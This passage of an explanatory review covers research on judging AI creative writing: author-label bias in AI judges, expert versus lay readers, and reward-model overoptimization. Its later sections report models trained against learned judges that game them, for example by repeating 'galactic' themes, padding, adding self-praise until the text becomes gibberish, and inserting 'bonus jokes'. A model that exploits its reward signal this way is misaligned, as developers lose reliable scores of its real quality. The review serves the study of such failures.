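Swapping the correct labels raised the share of choices for GPT-4's version by 13.7 percentage points among people and by 34.3 points among the models. All 13 models were more susceptible to the labels than people were on average. The two labels always changed together, so the figures combine any penalty for "AI" with any bonus for "human".

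Part of the effect might have been due to Queneau's fame, since the original label named him, so Haverals and Martin tested the models with other labels. The bias was about as large when the labels said only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", or presented the machine's version as the work of "an award-winning AI". A second experiment showed that the bias is not limited to GPT-4's writing. When 14 models each wrote all 30 styles and judged the results, the swap made a difference of 25.8 points.

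A reader who responds to the author's name isn't obviously making a mistake. Haverals and Martin point out that readers interpret a text partly by asking what its author intended, and some would say that the answer is part of the work's quality. But one of the 30 styles, the lipogram, has a rule that anyone can check. The text must avoid a particular letter, in this case *e*. Wright's translation never uses it, while GPT-4's version uses it nine times.

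With the correct labels, the AI models chose GPT-4's failed lipogram in 11 of 38 runs. With the labels swapped, they chose it in 23 of 36. One model praised it for leaving out the letter *e* throughout. With either labeling, most people chose the version that followed the rule. The number who chose the failed version fell from 12 of 31 with the correct labels to 6 of 33 with the labels swapped, though in groups this small the drop could be due to chance.

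People were easier to sway when the rule was vaguer. Apocope, for example, means cutting off the ends of words, and how much to cut is a matter of taste. Swapping the labels on this exercise shifted people's choices by 22 points and the models' by 53. The models' largest shift was on Cockney dialect, where they chose GPT-4's version in 9 of 39 runs under the correct labels and in 35 of 39 under the swapped ones. In a style called "Feminine", though, people shifted more than the models, by 21 points against 8. The models strongly preferred Queneau's version there even without labels, which may have limited the labels' effect.

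The models' stated reasons also changed with the labels. When the Cockney passage was correctly labelled as GPT-4's, Mistral Medium 3 dismissed it as "standard English with occasional slang". When the same passage was labelled as human-written, the model called it "more natural and less forced". *What is Good?* likewise reports that models' stated reasons do not always match their scores. A developer checking an AI judge for bias by reading its explanations could find a sensible-sounding reason for either verdict.

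Evaluators can avoid this bias by hiding the names, as Bhat and colleagues did in their advertising study. But the resulting win rates may be a poor guide to how people will receive the work when they know its source. People had a slight but statistically significant preference for GPT-4's versions when they saw no labels, but the preference disappeared when they saw the correct ones.

### Stories that aim at one dimension

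A judge can also respond to real merits but give too much weight to one of them. Sathya, Huang and Cheng (2026), in *Creativity Is Not Enjoyment*, tried to raise one merit at a time. They had Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro write 12 stories of 350 to 450 words, covering three topics in four tones, and intended each tone to raise a different dimension:

- A surreal tone was for novelty, which covers fresh vocabulary, an unusual plot and surprise.
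- A melancholic tone was for resonance, meaning emotional impact, empathy and food for thought.
- A witty tone was for "value", the paper's term for engagement, style and logical coherence.
- A clinical tone was for adherence to the prompt.

Each of 115 people read one story and immediately rated its creativity and how much they enjoyed it. They then rated 11 specific features on seven-point scales and gave a second creativity rating.

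The tones had the intended effect on three of the four dimensions. Surreal stories scored highest for novelty, melancholic ones for resonance and clinical ones for adherence. But the witty stories averaged 4.93 for value, below the melancholic stories' 5.15. Changing the tone is also a looser experiment than swapping a label, because it affects nearly everything in a story and changes several scores at once. The clinical stories, for instance, had by far the lowest resonance.

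Novelty helped to predict a story's creativity ratings (regression weight 0.31) but barely predicted enjoyment (−0.03). Resonance predicted both, with weights of 0.42 for creativity and 0.51 for enjoyment. A developer who trained a model on creativity ratings might therefore get stories that are more surprising but hardly more enjoyable.

Asking people to reflect may make this more likely. The 41 people who raised their creativity rating after rating the features had enjoyed their stories less (3.25 on average) than the 56 whose rating stayed the same (4.74). The two groups rated novelty similarly, but those who raised their rating had found the stories less coherent and less moving.

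Sathya and colleagues conclude that creativity and enjoyment are "orthogonal", but that claim is too strong. The first creativity rating had a correlation of 0.76 with enjoyment. Even after reflection, 95 of the 115 people placed their story high on both or low on both. Another 16 found their story creative but not enjoyable, and only four found theirs enjoyable but not creative.

The claim of orthogonality is based on a different correlation (−0.06), between the 11 features' weights for creativity and their weights for enjoyment. With only 11 pairs of weights, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.64 to 0.56, so the two sets of weights could be fairly similar or quite opposed. The 0.76 correlation may also be too high, since the same person gave both ratings and someone in a good mood may rate everything higher.

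The paper also doesn't compare average enjoyment across the four tones. Its evidence about enjoyment comes from correlations among readers' ratings, so it doesn't show that making a story more surreal would make people enjoy it less.

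## Comparing expert readers, ordinary readers and automatic judges

Researchers can change a text to see what a judge responds to, or give the same text to several kinds of judge to see how much the verdict depends on who is reading. If novelists prefer one of two stories and a general audience prefers the other, the differences between the stories are clues to what each group rewards. The disagreement doesn't establish which group is right, because that depends on the standard of quality. Most of the studies below use the judgment of trained writers, critics or magazine editors as that standard.

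### Why earlier studies disagreed

For several years, studies of AI writing seemed to conflict. Porter and Machery reported in 2024 that ordinary readers rated AI poems more favourably than poems by famous poets, including Shakespeare. Experts had reached the opposite verdict on fiction. In *Art or Artifice?*, first released in 2023, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues gave literary experts 12 stories from *The New Yorker* and 36 that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 had written from the same one-sentence plots. The human stories met far more of the 14 criteria for creativity. Those models are now obsolete, so the results matter mainly because they conflict.

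Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, looked for an explanation in the readers. They pooled five public collections, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, readability and how much the emotional tone varied. For each reader, they trained a statistical model that used the differences in features between two stories to predict which one the reader had rated higher. They used the features the model relied on most as a profile of that reader's taste.

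An algorithm then sorted the profiles into two groups without information about who the readers were. Most lay readers were in one group, where sentence complexity, readability and vocabulary mattered most. The other group included most of the experts, and there the range of themes, sentence rhythm, variety of rhetorical devices and emotional tone mattered more. Creative-writing students were split between the two. Marco and colleagues conclude that different kinds of reader value different things, and that this explains much of the conflict.

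The conclusion is plausible, but the data can't isolate it, because each collection had its own texts as well as its own readers. Four of the five show the problem:

| Texts | Human writers | Readers | Preferences for AI texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80-word film synopses | Contributors to public film databases | 68 business students | 57.6% |
| Comic stories from a single prompt | Writing students | 10 creative-writing students | 23.0% |
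| 600-word synopses of imaginary films | The novelist Patricio Pron | 6 literary experts | 13.1% |
| Short stories | *New Yorker* authors | 7 critics and writers | 2.2% |

Readers further down the table are more expert, but the human writing is also stronger, so business students might have preferred *The New Yorker* too. The AI systems also differ. The 23.0% for comic stories is an average over 12 models, several of them weak, and the same group of readers scored GPT-4 above the human writers on most dimensions.

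The taste profiles have a related weakness. GPT-4's synopses were far more cheerful than Pron's, with an average sentiment score of 0.78 against 0.05, so a critic who preferred Pron for any reason would get a profile in which emotional tone seems important. Marco and colleagues acknowledge that their models show associations, not causes. The finding on vocabulary needs even more caution. Their measure of lexical diversity divides a word count by a segment count, so it can't be negative, yet the averages they report for the 80-word synopses are −646 for the human texts and −239 for the AI texts.

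### The same excerpts before both groups

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, avoided this problem by showing both groups the same excerpts. They chose 50 acclaimed authors, from Virginia Woolf to Sally Rooney, and paid 28 writers to imitate them. Nearly all the writers had trained or were training in American creative-writing programmes. Each assignment included 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style, and a content outline for a new passage of 200 to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

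For 30 living authors, Chakrabarty and Dhillon also fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on each author's complete books. They had GPT-4o summarise every passage, then trained it to write each passage from its summary. They left out of the training data the passage it would be asked to write in the test, and the outputs shared little wording with the originals, so the model was not simply copying.

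The 28 writers then served as expert judges, alongside 131 college-educated lay readers. None of the judges knew which excerpts came from a model, and no writer judged their own work. Three experts and five lay readers compared each pair, and the majority decided.

| AI version | Question | Pairs in which experts chose AI | Pairs in which lay readers chose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Which is better written? | 17.3% | 56.0% |
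| Prompted | Which is closer to the author's style? | 28.0% | 47.3% |
| Fine-tuned | Which is better written? | 62.2% | 68.9% |
| Fine-tuned | Which is closer to the author's style? | 81.1% | 80.0% |

When the AI was only prompted, experts preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of pairs. Lay readers had no clear preference: they chose the AI excerpt in 56% of 150 pairs, which is within the range expected by chance, although the paper's abstract describes them as consistently preferring AI writing. After fine-tuning, both groups leaned towards the AI, and the gap between them on writing quality shrank from 38.7 percentage points to 6.7.

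Majority voting makes these preferences look stronger than they were. If five readers vote independently and each has a 60% chance of choosing the AI's excerpt, the majority chooses it 68% of the time. The lay readers' 68.9% could therefore come from individual votes that split about 60 to 40. The experts' 62.2% is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval is roughly 52% to 72%, and probably wider because the 90 pairs come from only 30 authors. The two conditions differed in more than the fine-tuning, since the prompted excerpts came from three models and covered all 50 authors. Still, it is hard to explain a 45-point swing among the experts by such details.

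This is the clearest case so far of appeal and expert approval rising together. Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that fine-tuning removed the clichés, awkward phrases and overly ornate language that experts had used to recognise AI text. If those faults also mildly annoyed lay readers, or at least didn't appeal to them, removing the faults would help with both groups.

The fine-tuning trained the model to reproduce passages by admired authors and never used a judge's score, so it did not reward features merely because readers were likely to choose them. The result shows that a model's appeal to the public and its standing with experts can improve together when it learns from good examples. It does not show whether both would keep improving if developers then trained the model on lay readers' votes. The reasons that readers gave for their choices suggest where the two might diverge.

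#### The reasons each group gave

Lay readers most often praised an excerpt because it "flows well", was better organised or easier to follow. They also mentioned emotion, but usually in general terms such as "moving" or "powerful". One lay reader of a David Foster Wallace imitation asked why the sentences were "so unbearably long". Wallace is famous for very long sentences, so the reader was complaining about something the imitation got right.

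Experts wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words against 79, and more often quoted the lines they had in mind. They discussed the narrator's point of view, the characters' inner lives, and whether an image supported the theme. They also marked down excerpts that explained too much. Working separately, two experts objected that the narrator in the same imitation of Annie Ernaux spelled out what the dialogue had already made clear. A reader who values ease above all might welcome this over-explaining, so training on lay votes could bring it back.

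Expert and lay readers sometimes made the same choice for different reasons. For an imitation of Marilynne Robinson, an expert and a lay reader both chose the fine-tuned model's excerpt. The expert pointed to the rhythm of its parallel clauses, while the lay reader called it "very poetic" and picked out an image as beautiful.

Ease of reading influenced experts too. In interviews after the experiment, one writer admitted to having looked "primarily for just readability" and worried about choosing the easier excerpt over the more distinctive one. Some experts may therefore have voted for the fine-tuned model because its writing was polished. Excerpts of at most 450 words also favor polished writing, because they leave little room for a plot to fall apart or a character to become inconsistent.

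### What AI judges prefer

An AI judge could in principle resemble either group. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared one with human raters on 200 short stories. Half came from a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to prompts. The rest came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which wrote 20 each. A group of 115 people, ranging from professors to readers with no academic background, rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions. Meta's Llama 3.3 did the same, scoring each dimension in a separate request so that its score for fluency, say, would not affect its score for originality. Neither the people nor the model was told who wrote each story.

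Llama gave the AI stories a perfect average of 5.00 on six dimensions: effectiveness, elaboration, fluency, originality, value and overall creativity. The human raters' averages for the same stories on those dimensions ran from 3.08 to 3.63. Five of the 11 dimensions show how the two sets of scores differ:

| Dimension | People: human stories | People: AI stories | Llama: human stories | Llama: AI stories |
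|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |

Llama gave high scores to both AI and human stories, so any favouritism has to be judged by the gap between the two. On nine of the 11 dimensions, the gap in favour of AI stories was larger in Llama's scores than in people's. For novelty, it was 0.70 points for Llama and 0.15 for the human raters. For overall creativity, however, the gaps were almost identical, at 0.10 and 0.11. Llama's is statistically significant only because its scores hardly varied, and its score of 4.90 for human stories left almost no room for a larger gap.

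Tutone and colleagues call this pattern self-preference, which normally means a judge's tendency to score its own writing above equally good writing by others. Earlier research has found this tendency in language models. But Llama wrote none of these stories, so the experiment shows a preference for AI text in general. That may be the worse problem, because a developer can avoid strict self-preference by choosing a judge from another company, but would not avoid a general preference for AI text that way.

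One possible cause is familiarity. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of *N* tokens (words or parts of words), it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \left(p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_N\right)^{-1/N}$$

where *p*₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token, *p*₂ the probability that it gave to the second after seeing the first, and so on. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens. On all 11 dimensions, Llama gave lower scores to stories with higher perplexity. This was true even of surprise and originality, where one might expect unpredictable text to do well. AI models tend to write text that other AI models find predictable, so a judge that rewards predictability would favour AI stories without recognising them as such. Human raters also gave slightly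 lower scores to high-perplexity stories, though, so the liking for predictable prose is not peculiar to machines.

AI judges don't always prefer AI text either. Without author labels, the AI models in Haverals and Martin's experiment had no overall preference between GPT-4's versions and Queneau's, although some may have recognised his famous book. Tutone and colleagues, by contrast, used stories by anonymous amateurs and asked for absolute scores instead of choices. We can't tell how common the bias is from a single judge in one study and a single famous book in another, but anyone comparing human with AI writing has reason to test for it.

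The human ratings might make the AI stories look better or worse than they are. About 91% of the raters were native Italian speakers, and everyone could choose between English and Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so people who read them in Italian read a machine's prose, which could have hidden differences in style between the human and AI stories. Each story also had only 2.2 human ratings on average, which makes the scores noisy and limits how closely any judge could match them. Among the human-written stories, the correlation between Llama's scores and people's was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. More ratings per story would probably have raised the first two correlations, but would have done little for one as low as 0.01.

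For a developer choosing among AI stories, the perfect scores are a bigger problem than the bias. If every story gets 5 for creativity, choosing by score is the same as picking at random. Asking the judge to rank the stories would at least require it to distinguish between them.

#### Stated reasons and actual scores

AI judges can sound like experts. In *What is Good?*, DeepSeek R1 rated 30 texts, from Toni Morrison's *Beloved* to anonymous forum posts, and wrote out its reasoning before each rating. In that reasoning, it consistently valued craft, depth and a distinctive voice, and placed deliberate choices above mere correctness. Competent news reports, for example, got only about 6 out of 10. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experts gave similar reasons for their choices.

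The model's scores differed somewhat from its reasoning. The researcher rewrote five famous passages, weakening one feature at a time, and had the model score each version five times. Simplifying the sentence structure lowered scores by 2.78 points on average, making the voice generic lowered them by 2.34 and flattening the rhythm lowered them by 1.99. Removing the imagery lowered scores by only 0.56 points, and replacing precise words with common ones lowered them by 0.41, although the model's reasoning often included praise for precise word choice.

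DeepSeek may also have penalised plain words only slightly because it recognised the passages. In its reasoning, it identified four of the five passages in the literary tier by author or title, and recognising *Beloved* could keep the score high even after "spiteful" is changed to "mean". Imitations of the five literary passages, on new subjects, averaged 7.8, compared with 9.3 for the originals. The imitations may have scored lower because they weren't famous or because they were less well written. No human readers scored the altered passages, so experts who praise vocabulary might also have lowered their scores only slightly.

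### Counting unusual word sequences

A computed metric avoids favouritism and the influence of fame because it involves no opinion. One popular approach measures how many of a text's word sequences are new. The Creativity Index, for example, compares a text with a huge sample of the web. For each length from 5 to 12 words, it finds the share of the text's words that do not belong to any matching sequence of at least that length. It then adds up these shares, so a text made up of stock phrases scores low.

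Marco and colleagues cite a finding that professional authors score 66.2% higher on the index than language models do. But the index was almost useless for ranking Tutone and colleagues' stories. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.07 for creativity and no more than 0.11 for any other dimension. The other computed metrics were little better, with most of their correlations with human ratings between −0.2 and 0.2.

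A creative phrase has to be appropriate as well as new. "A jacket of nine wet parliaments" is almost certainly new, but it is meaningless. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2026), Saakyan and colleagues had writers judge individual expressions, and 91% of those with highly novel word sequences did not count as creative.

Novelty could still be a useful clue despite that figure. If only 3% of all expressions were creative, a rate of 9% among the most novel ones would be three times as high. But the metric becomes less reliable when someone selects or trains for it, because writing nonsense is by far the easiest way to produce new word sequences. The phrases that Heilig used to fool GPT-5 would score well on any such count.

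### Ninety poems and a reversed ranking

*Human Competence in Creativity Evaluation* (Lamb, Brown and Clarke, 2015) complicates the pattern so far, in which experts have looked like the most demanding judges and automatic judges like the least reliable. The study used 90 poems: 30 from *Poetry*, one of the most prestigious magazines in the field, 30 from small online magazines that paid $5 to $10 a poem, and 30 from the beginners' section of a critique forum, excluding any that a moderator had praised. The standard of quality was therefore the judgment of editors.

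American crowd workers rated the poems from −4 to 4 on statements such as "This is a high quality poem". In one version of the questionnaire, the beginners' poems averaged 1.40 for quality, those from small magazines 0.67 and those from *Poetry* 0.23. The order was the same for the poet's apparent skill and for how much readers liked the poem. Careless workers could not have produced this pattern, because random answers would have given all three groups similar averages.

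Lamb and colleagues attribute the crowd's preference for amateur poems to the difficulty of the poems in *Poetry*, which rely on allusion and implication. The magazine publishes a discussion guide for its readers. The crowd clearly ranked *Poetry* first only on novelty, and Lamb and colleagues suspect that "novel" often meant "hard to understand". To test this explanation, they repeated the experiment with children's poems, ten by published authors such as Shel Silverstein and ten by amateurs. The preference for amateurs disappeared. Published poems scored somewhat higher on most measures, but no difference was statistically significant. With only 20 poems the test was weak, so it supports the explanation but does not show that the crowd could recognise good children's verse.

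Ten years later, Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?*, gave the same 90 poems to Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o. They measured rank correlation with the three tiers, where 1 means close agreement with the editors and −1 means the reverse order. The crowd's quality ratings had scored −0.33, and its best measure, novelty, had scored 0.38. When the models judged one poem at a time and assigned it to a tier, GPT-4o scored 0.62 and Claude 0.57. When the models ranked random batches of 15 poems and the researchers averaged 100 such rankings, Claude's quality ranking scored 0.87.

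This is a striking improvement, but information other than the poems' text may have contributed to it. The prompts asked the models to list the poems by author and title, which suggests that the authors' names were visible. Haverals and Martin found that AI judges respond strongly to names, and a judge could use a published poet's name as a clue without being able to evaluate poetry. The poems had also been available for about ten years, so some may have been in the models' training data along with the name of the magazine.

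Another result gives reason to doubt that the models were judging each quality separately. Sawicki and colleagues asked for one ranking by innovativeness, defined as being unlike other poems, and another by similarity, defined as the reverse. The two rankings should have been roughly opposite, but Claude put the poems from *Poetry* at the top of both, with average scores of 10.83 for innovativeness and 11.22 for similarity, against 4.26 and 4.13 for the beginners' poems. It seems to have ranked the poems by general merit, or by signs of professional publication, whatever the question was. Scores from such a judge on several dimensions would all measure the same thing.

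Even so, the result shows that an AI judge can agree with editors much more closely than a crowd does. This is consistent with Llama's poor results on the Reddit stories, because the tasks were different. The poems ranged from top professional work to beginners' work that moderators had told them to fix, so they were easy to rank. Claude judged the poems in batches and had to choose between them, while Llama could give every story a 5. Sawicki and colleagues also compared their judge with editors, whereas Tutone and colleagues compared theirs with a mixed group of readers. A judge that matched the editors on these 90 poems would, by definition, have been a bad guide to what the crowd liked.

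### Do experts simply have another taste?

If editors like difficult poems and most people don't, the editors may just have an unusual taste rather than a better sense of quality. How far experts agree with one another is a partial test of this, since a panel whose members all wanted different things could hardly set a standard.

In *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and Cole (2009) had ten published writers and 106 college students rate the creativity of 203 very short stories, which other students had written in ten minutes. The judges worked alone and were given no criteria. The ten experts' average ratings had a reliability of 0.92, on a scale where 1 means that another panel of the same kind would produce the same ranking. For ten students, the reliability would have been 0.53.

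A standard formula relates the reliability of a panel of *k* judges to that of a single judge, *r*₁:

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r_1}{1+(k-1)\,r_1}$$

The panel figures imply about 0.55 for one expert and about 0.10 for one student, so two experts who rate the same stories will agree to a fair extent, while two students will hardly agree at all. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found a similar difference using kappa, which is 0 when judges agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. For writing quality, kappa was 0.41 to 0.67 among experts and 0.07 to 0.22 among lay readers. If chance agreement is 50%, two experts chose the same excerpt about 70% to 84% of the time, and two lay readers about 54% to 61% of the time.

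Low agreement among lay readers could mean that they choose carelessly, or that they have consistent but different tastes. Asking the same people again a month later would help tell the two apart. Either way, a large enough group gives a stable average, and the 106 students together were as reliable as the ten experts.

A stable average can still differ from the experts' average. The correlation between the two groups' ratings was 0.71. Correcting for the remaining noise in both panels raises it to 0.71/√(0.924 × 0.925), or about 0.77, which is roughly the correlation we would expect if both panels were unlimited in size. Collecting more votes, even thousands in a public arena, therefore gives a more precise estimate of what voters like but can't close the gap with experts.

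Experts and students agreed far less about poems. An earlier study by the same group, using 205 student poems, found a correlation of only 0.22 between their ratings. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that people judge fiction more like experts do because they read more fiction than poetry. That explanation fits the crowd workers' trouble with *Poetry*, and it suggests that lay votes are a better proxy for expert opinion on popular fiction than on poetry.

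Agreement among the experts does not by itself refute the objection, because people who attended the same workshops could share a fashion and apply it consistently. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experts were mostly between 25 and 35, all lived in the United States, and had nearly all attended similar programmes. But loyalty to human writers, or to their own classmates, does not explain their choices, since they chose the fine-tuned model in most pairs in the blind test. They also based their choices on details another reader can check, such as a sentence that repeats what the dialogue has already made clear.

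Other people can also learn the experts' standard. Kaufman and colleagues describe an experiment by Dollinger and Shafran in which five people with backgrounds in psychology studied drawings that artists had already scored, then rated 20 new ones. Their ratings correlated with the artists' at 0.87 and 0.90. In an older study by Teresa Amabile, ratings of collages by psychologists without such preparation correlated with artists' ratings at only 0.44. The experiments were small and used different kinds of artwork, so the comparison is rough. It suggests that people can learn to see the features experts see, although those features could reflect fashion rather than quality.

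Expert agreement shows that a standard exists and that experts apply it fairly consistently, but the objection is right that an evaluator still has to decide whether that standard is the relevant one. Kaufman and colleagues note that a popular vote may be a poor measure of creativity and still a good measure of commercial prospects. A publisher of holiday thrillers might reasonably give more weight to the 106 students than to the ten writers. Novelists also have no special authority on whether a rain jacket's description is true.

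Expert agreement also doesn't automatically carry over to new kinds of work. Lamb, Brown and Clarke (2016), in *Evaluating digital poetry*, asked graduate students in experimental digital media to judge recent digital poems. The students agreed about the best and worst poems but not about the rest. Selecting from a large pool of AI outputs usually means choosing among many middling ones, so an evaluator who relies on a panel needs to measure how well its members agree on those.

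## Training stories and jokes to please a judge

Comparing judges shows which features each one rewards, but to test Goodhart's law, researchers have to push a score up. They train a model to raise one score, save copies of it during training, and assess each copy's writing on a measure that the score was not built to capture.

### The training loop

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained an open model to write short stories, using a loop that is now standard. In each round the model received 32 prompts and wrote 16 stories for each. A reward model gave every story a score. The training program then compared each score *r* with the average for the *G* = 16 stories from the same prompt:

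$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} r_g$$

The difference *A* is called the story's advantage. The program adjusted the model to make stories with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, and the next round began.

Suppose four stories score 3, 4, 4 and 9. The average is 5, so their advantages are −2, −1, −1 and +4. The update makes all of the fourth story's wording more likely, whether it scored 9 because of a good plot or a space battle. After 200 rounds and about 100,000 stories, any feature that tends to accompany high scores can become common in the model's stories.

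Many developers also penalise the model for drifting from its starting point. The model then maximises

$$E[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model and β sets the size of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, *D*, is the average of ln(π/π₀) over the texts that the trained model writes. If those texts are typically 20 times as likely under the trained model as under the original, the divergence is about ln 20, or 3. The starting model already writes readable prose, so staying close to it protects qualities that the score misses.

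### The gold score that peaked and fell

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, from 2022, is the best-known measurement of this kind. Having people rate outputs at every stage would have cost too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, optimised a language model against each proxy, and tracked the gold score. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell.

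With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed one curve when the system picked the best of *n* answers and another under reinforcement learning, the kind of training described above:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here α reflects how fast quality improves at the start, and β reflects how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gain. This β is unrelated to the penalty weight above. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-*n*, the peak is at *d* = α/2β, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

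The researchers settled on the best-of-*n* formula using up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The peak also means that independent, normally distributed errors can't be the whole explanation. The drift penalty worked like stopping early. It made the gold score level off sooner but didn't improve it at any given distance from the starting model.

More preference data delays the trouble, though slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

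$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\ K\}}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. The logarithm has the same origin as the 2.51 standard deviations that an editor gains from 100 drafts. A limited set of comparisons can identify the best of only so many answers, and the expected best of a larger pool rises very slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles ln *M*, which raises the ceiling by only about 41%.

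Both studies used a model as the gold standard, so the curves show how well a small model's imitation of a larger one holds up under optimization. They don't show when a human reader would notice a decline, and neither study was specifically about creative writing.

### Stories that became galactic

Baldo and colleagues took their reward model from *LitBench* (2025), a collection of paired stories from a Reddit writing forum. LitBench's human evaluation supported selecting better stories with a reward model that did well on its test. Training a model to raise its reward-model score is a much harder test of the reward model. As the outside measure, Baldo and colleagues had a different AI model, GLM 5.2, score 96 stories from each saved copy on the 22 criteria of a creative-writing benchmark.

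The reward score rose throughout training, while the benchmark score peaked at 58.9 out of 100 and ended at 54.8. Some of that drop may be luck, since the highest of several noisy results is usually an overestimate, but the average over the last quarter of training was also low, at 56.0.

By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The reward model scored each story separately, and the training loop compared it only with others from the same prompt, so neither penalized repeating the theme across prompts. A galactic war isn't a fault in a single story, so a reader who saw only one wouldn't object either.

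Baldo and colleagues also ran a version in which GLM 5.2 inspected samples during training and described 15 faults that the reward model seemed to reward. Some stories ran far past their natural ending, added sentimental epilogues, or had a villain give up after one short speech. In others, characters exchanged lines that sounded profound but contradicted each other, much like the nonsense Heilig used to fool GPT-5. A smaller model then checked every new story for these faults and subtracted half a point for each one.

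With the penalties, the benchmark score peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because GLM 5.2 both chose the faults to penalise and scored the benchmark. In a parallel experiment on counselling conversations, two other AI judges confirmed the advantage, but the paper reports no such check for fiction. The decline without penalties is more reliable evidence, since GLM 5.2 was not used in that training.

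For counselling, the researchers tried to repair the reward model by adding about 15,000 comparisons that targeted the faults they had found. Training against the repaired model produced the same rise and fall, with mostly different faults.

### Padding and self-praise

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of rewarding a model for its writing, mainly in Chinese. One reward model gave each text a single score. The other wrote a critique of two texts and scored them against each other. Training started from a base model, which had learned to continue text but had not been specially trained to follow instructions.

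| Model | Public benchmark (WritingBench) | In-house test |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| After training on single scores | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| After training on pairwise critiques | 8.29 | 3.84 |

The model with the best score on the public benchmark wrote worse than the one trained on critiques, and Jia and colleagues report that its responses had degenerated into largely unreadable gibberish. About 22% of its average response explained how well the text met the request, compared with 4% for the other model, and its responses were 45% longer. It still scored higher than the untrained model on the in-house test, so by that measure the training had helped, but much less than the public benchmark suggested.

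The single-score reward model agreed with people on 64.7% of creative-writing pairs and the pairwise model on 57.5%, yet the pairwise model was the better one to train against. Choosing between them by accuracy on a fixed set of texts would therefore have led to the wrong choice. The two runs also used different training algorithms, which may explain part of the difference in results. The single-score model may also have the kind of fault that Gui and colleagues describe, which appears only at the highest scores.

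Training on a judge's scores can also produce writing that people prefer. When Jia and colleagues applied the pairwise method to a model that could already follow instructions, human raters preferred the new version in 47 of 166 cases and the old one in 13, with 106 ties. Against a version trained on single scores, the new model won 28 comparisons and lost 18, but chance alone would produce a margin that large about one time in five. A judge's score can therefore be a useful target for a while, and training with a single-score reward model doesn't always lead to gibberish.

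Training can encourage either padding or brevity, depending on how the judge scores outputs. The model in *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), which had to meet length requirements, sometimes inserted lightly reworded copies of its own passages. It also started using stock openings such as "Early morning..." and sophisticated-sounding words that its reward model favoured. In *POLARIS* (2026), the judge marked stories down for certain faults, which inflated the scores of short outputs because they had fewer sentences where those faults could occur. The researchers had to add a correction for length.

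### The funniest joke, according to GPT-4.1

*Generating the funniest joke with RL according to GPT-4.1*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write funnier jokes, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scoring them.

The author began by asking GPT-4.1 to rate how funny each joke was from 1 to 5. Qwen was soon repeating classic jokes endlessly. These may have deserved their scores, but repeating them was not much of an achievement. The author then gave GPT-4.1 more detailed instructions that included credit for originality, and Qwen switched to absurdities. It also tended to add "bonus jokes" at the end, which GPT-4.1 rewarded. One of these, about a tiny alien spaceship, helped a joke score 6 out of 10 for humour and 7 for originality.

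The author next asked GPT-4.1 to rate only humour, but to take originality into account. The top jokes now scored 9 out of 10, but GPT-4.1 seemed, oddly, to favour jokes about people being scammed by the devil. Restarting from an earlier copy of Qwen led to another joke that GPT-4.1 rated highly and that was just as absurd. The author concluded that Qwen had learned to write "the sort of garbage that GPT-4.1 likes".

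This is one person's opinion of a few jokes, and the post has no human ratings from before and after training. GPT-4.1 may have been a poor judge of humour from the start, in which case training exposed an existing bias more than it created a new failure. Better instructions might help. One reader found that Claude lowered its rating of a joke from 6 to 3 when asked to be completely honest about both good and bad jokes. When another reader tried a similar request, Claude said the joke was disjointed but still gave it a 7.

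### When the outside judge fails too

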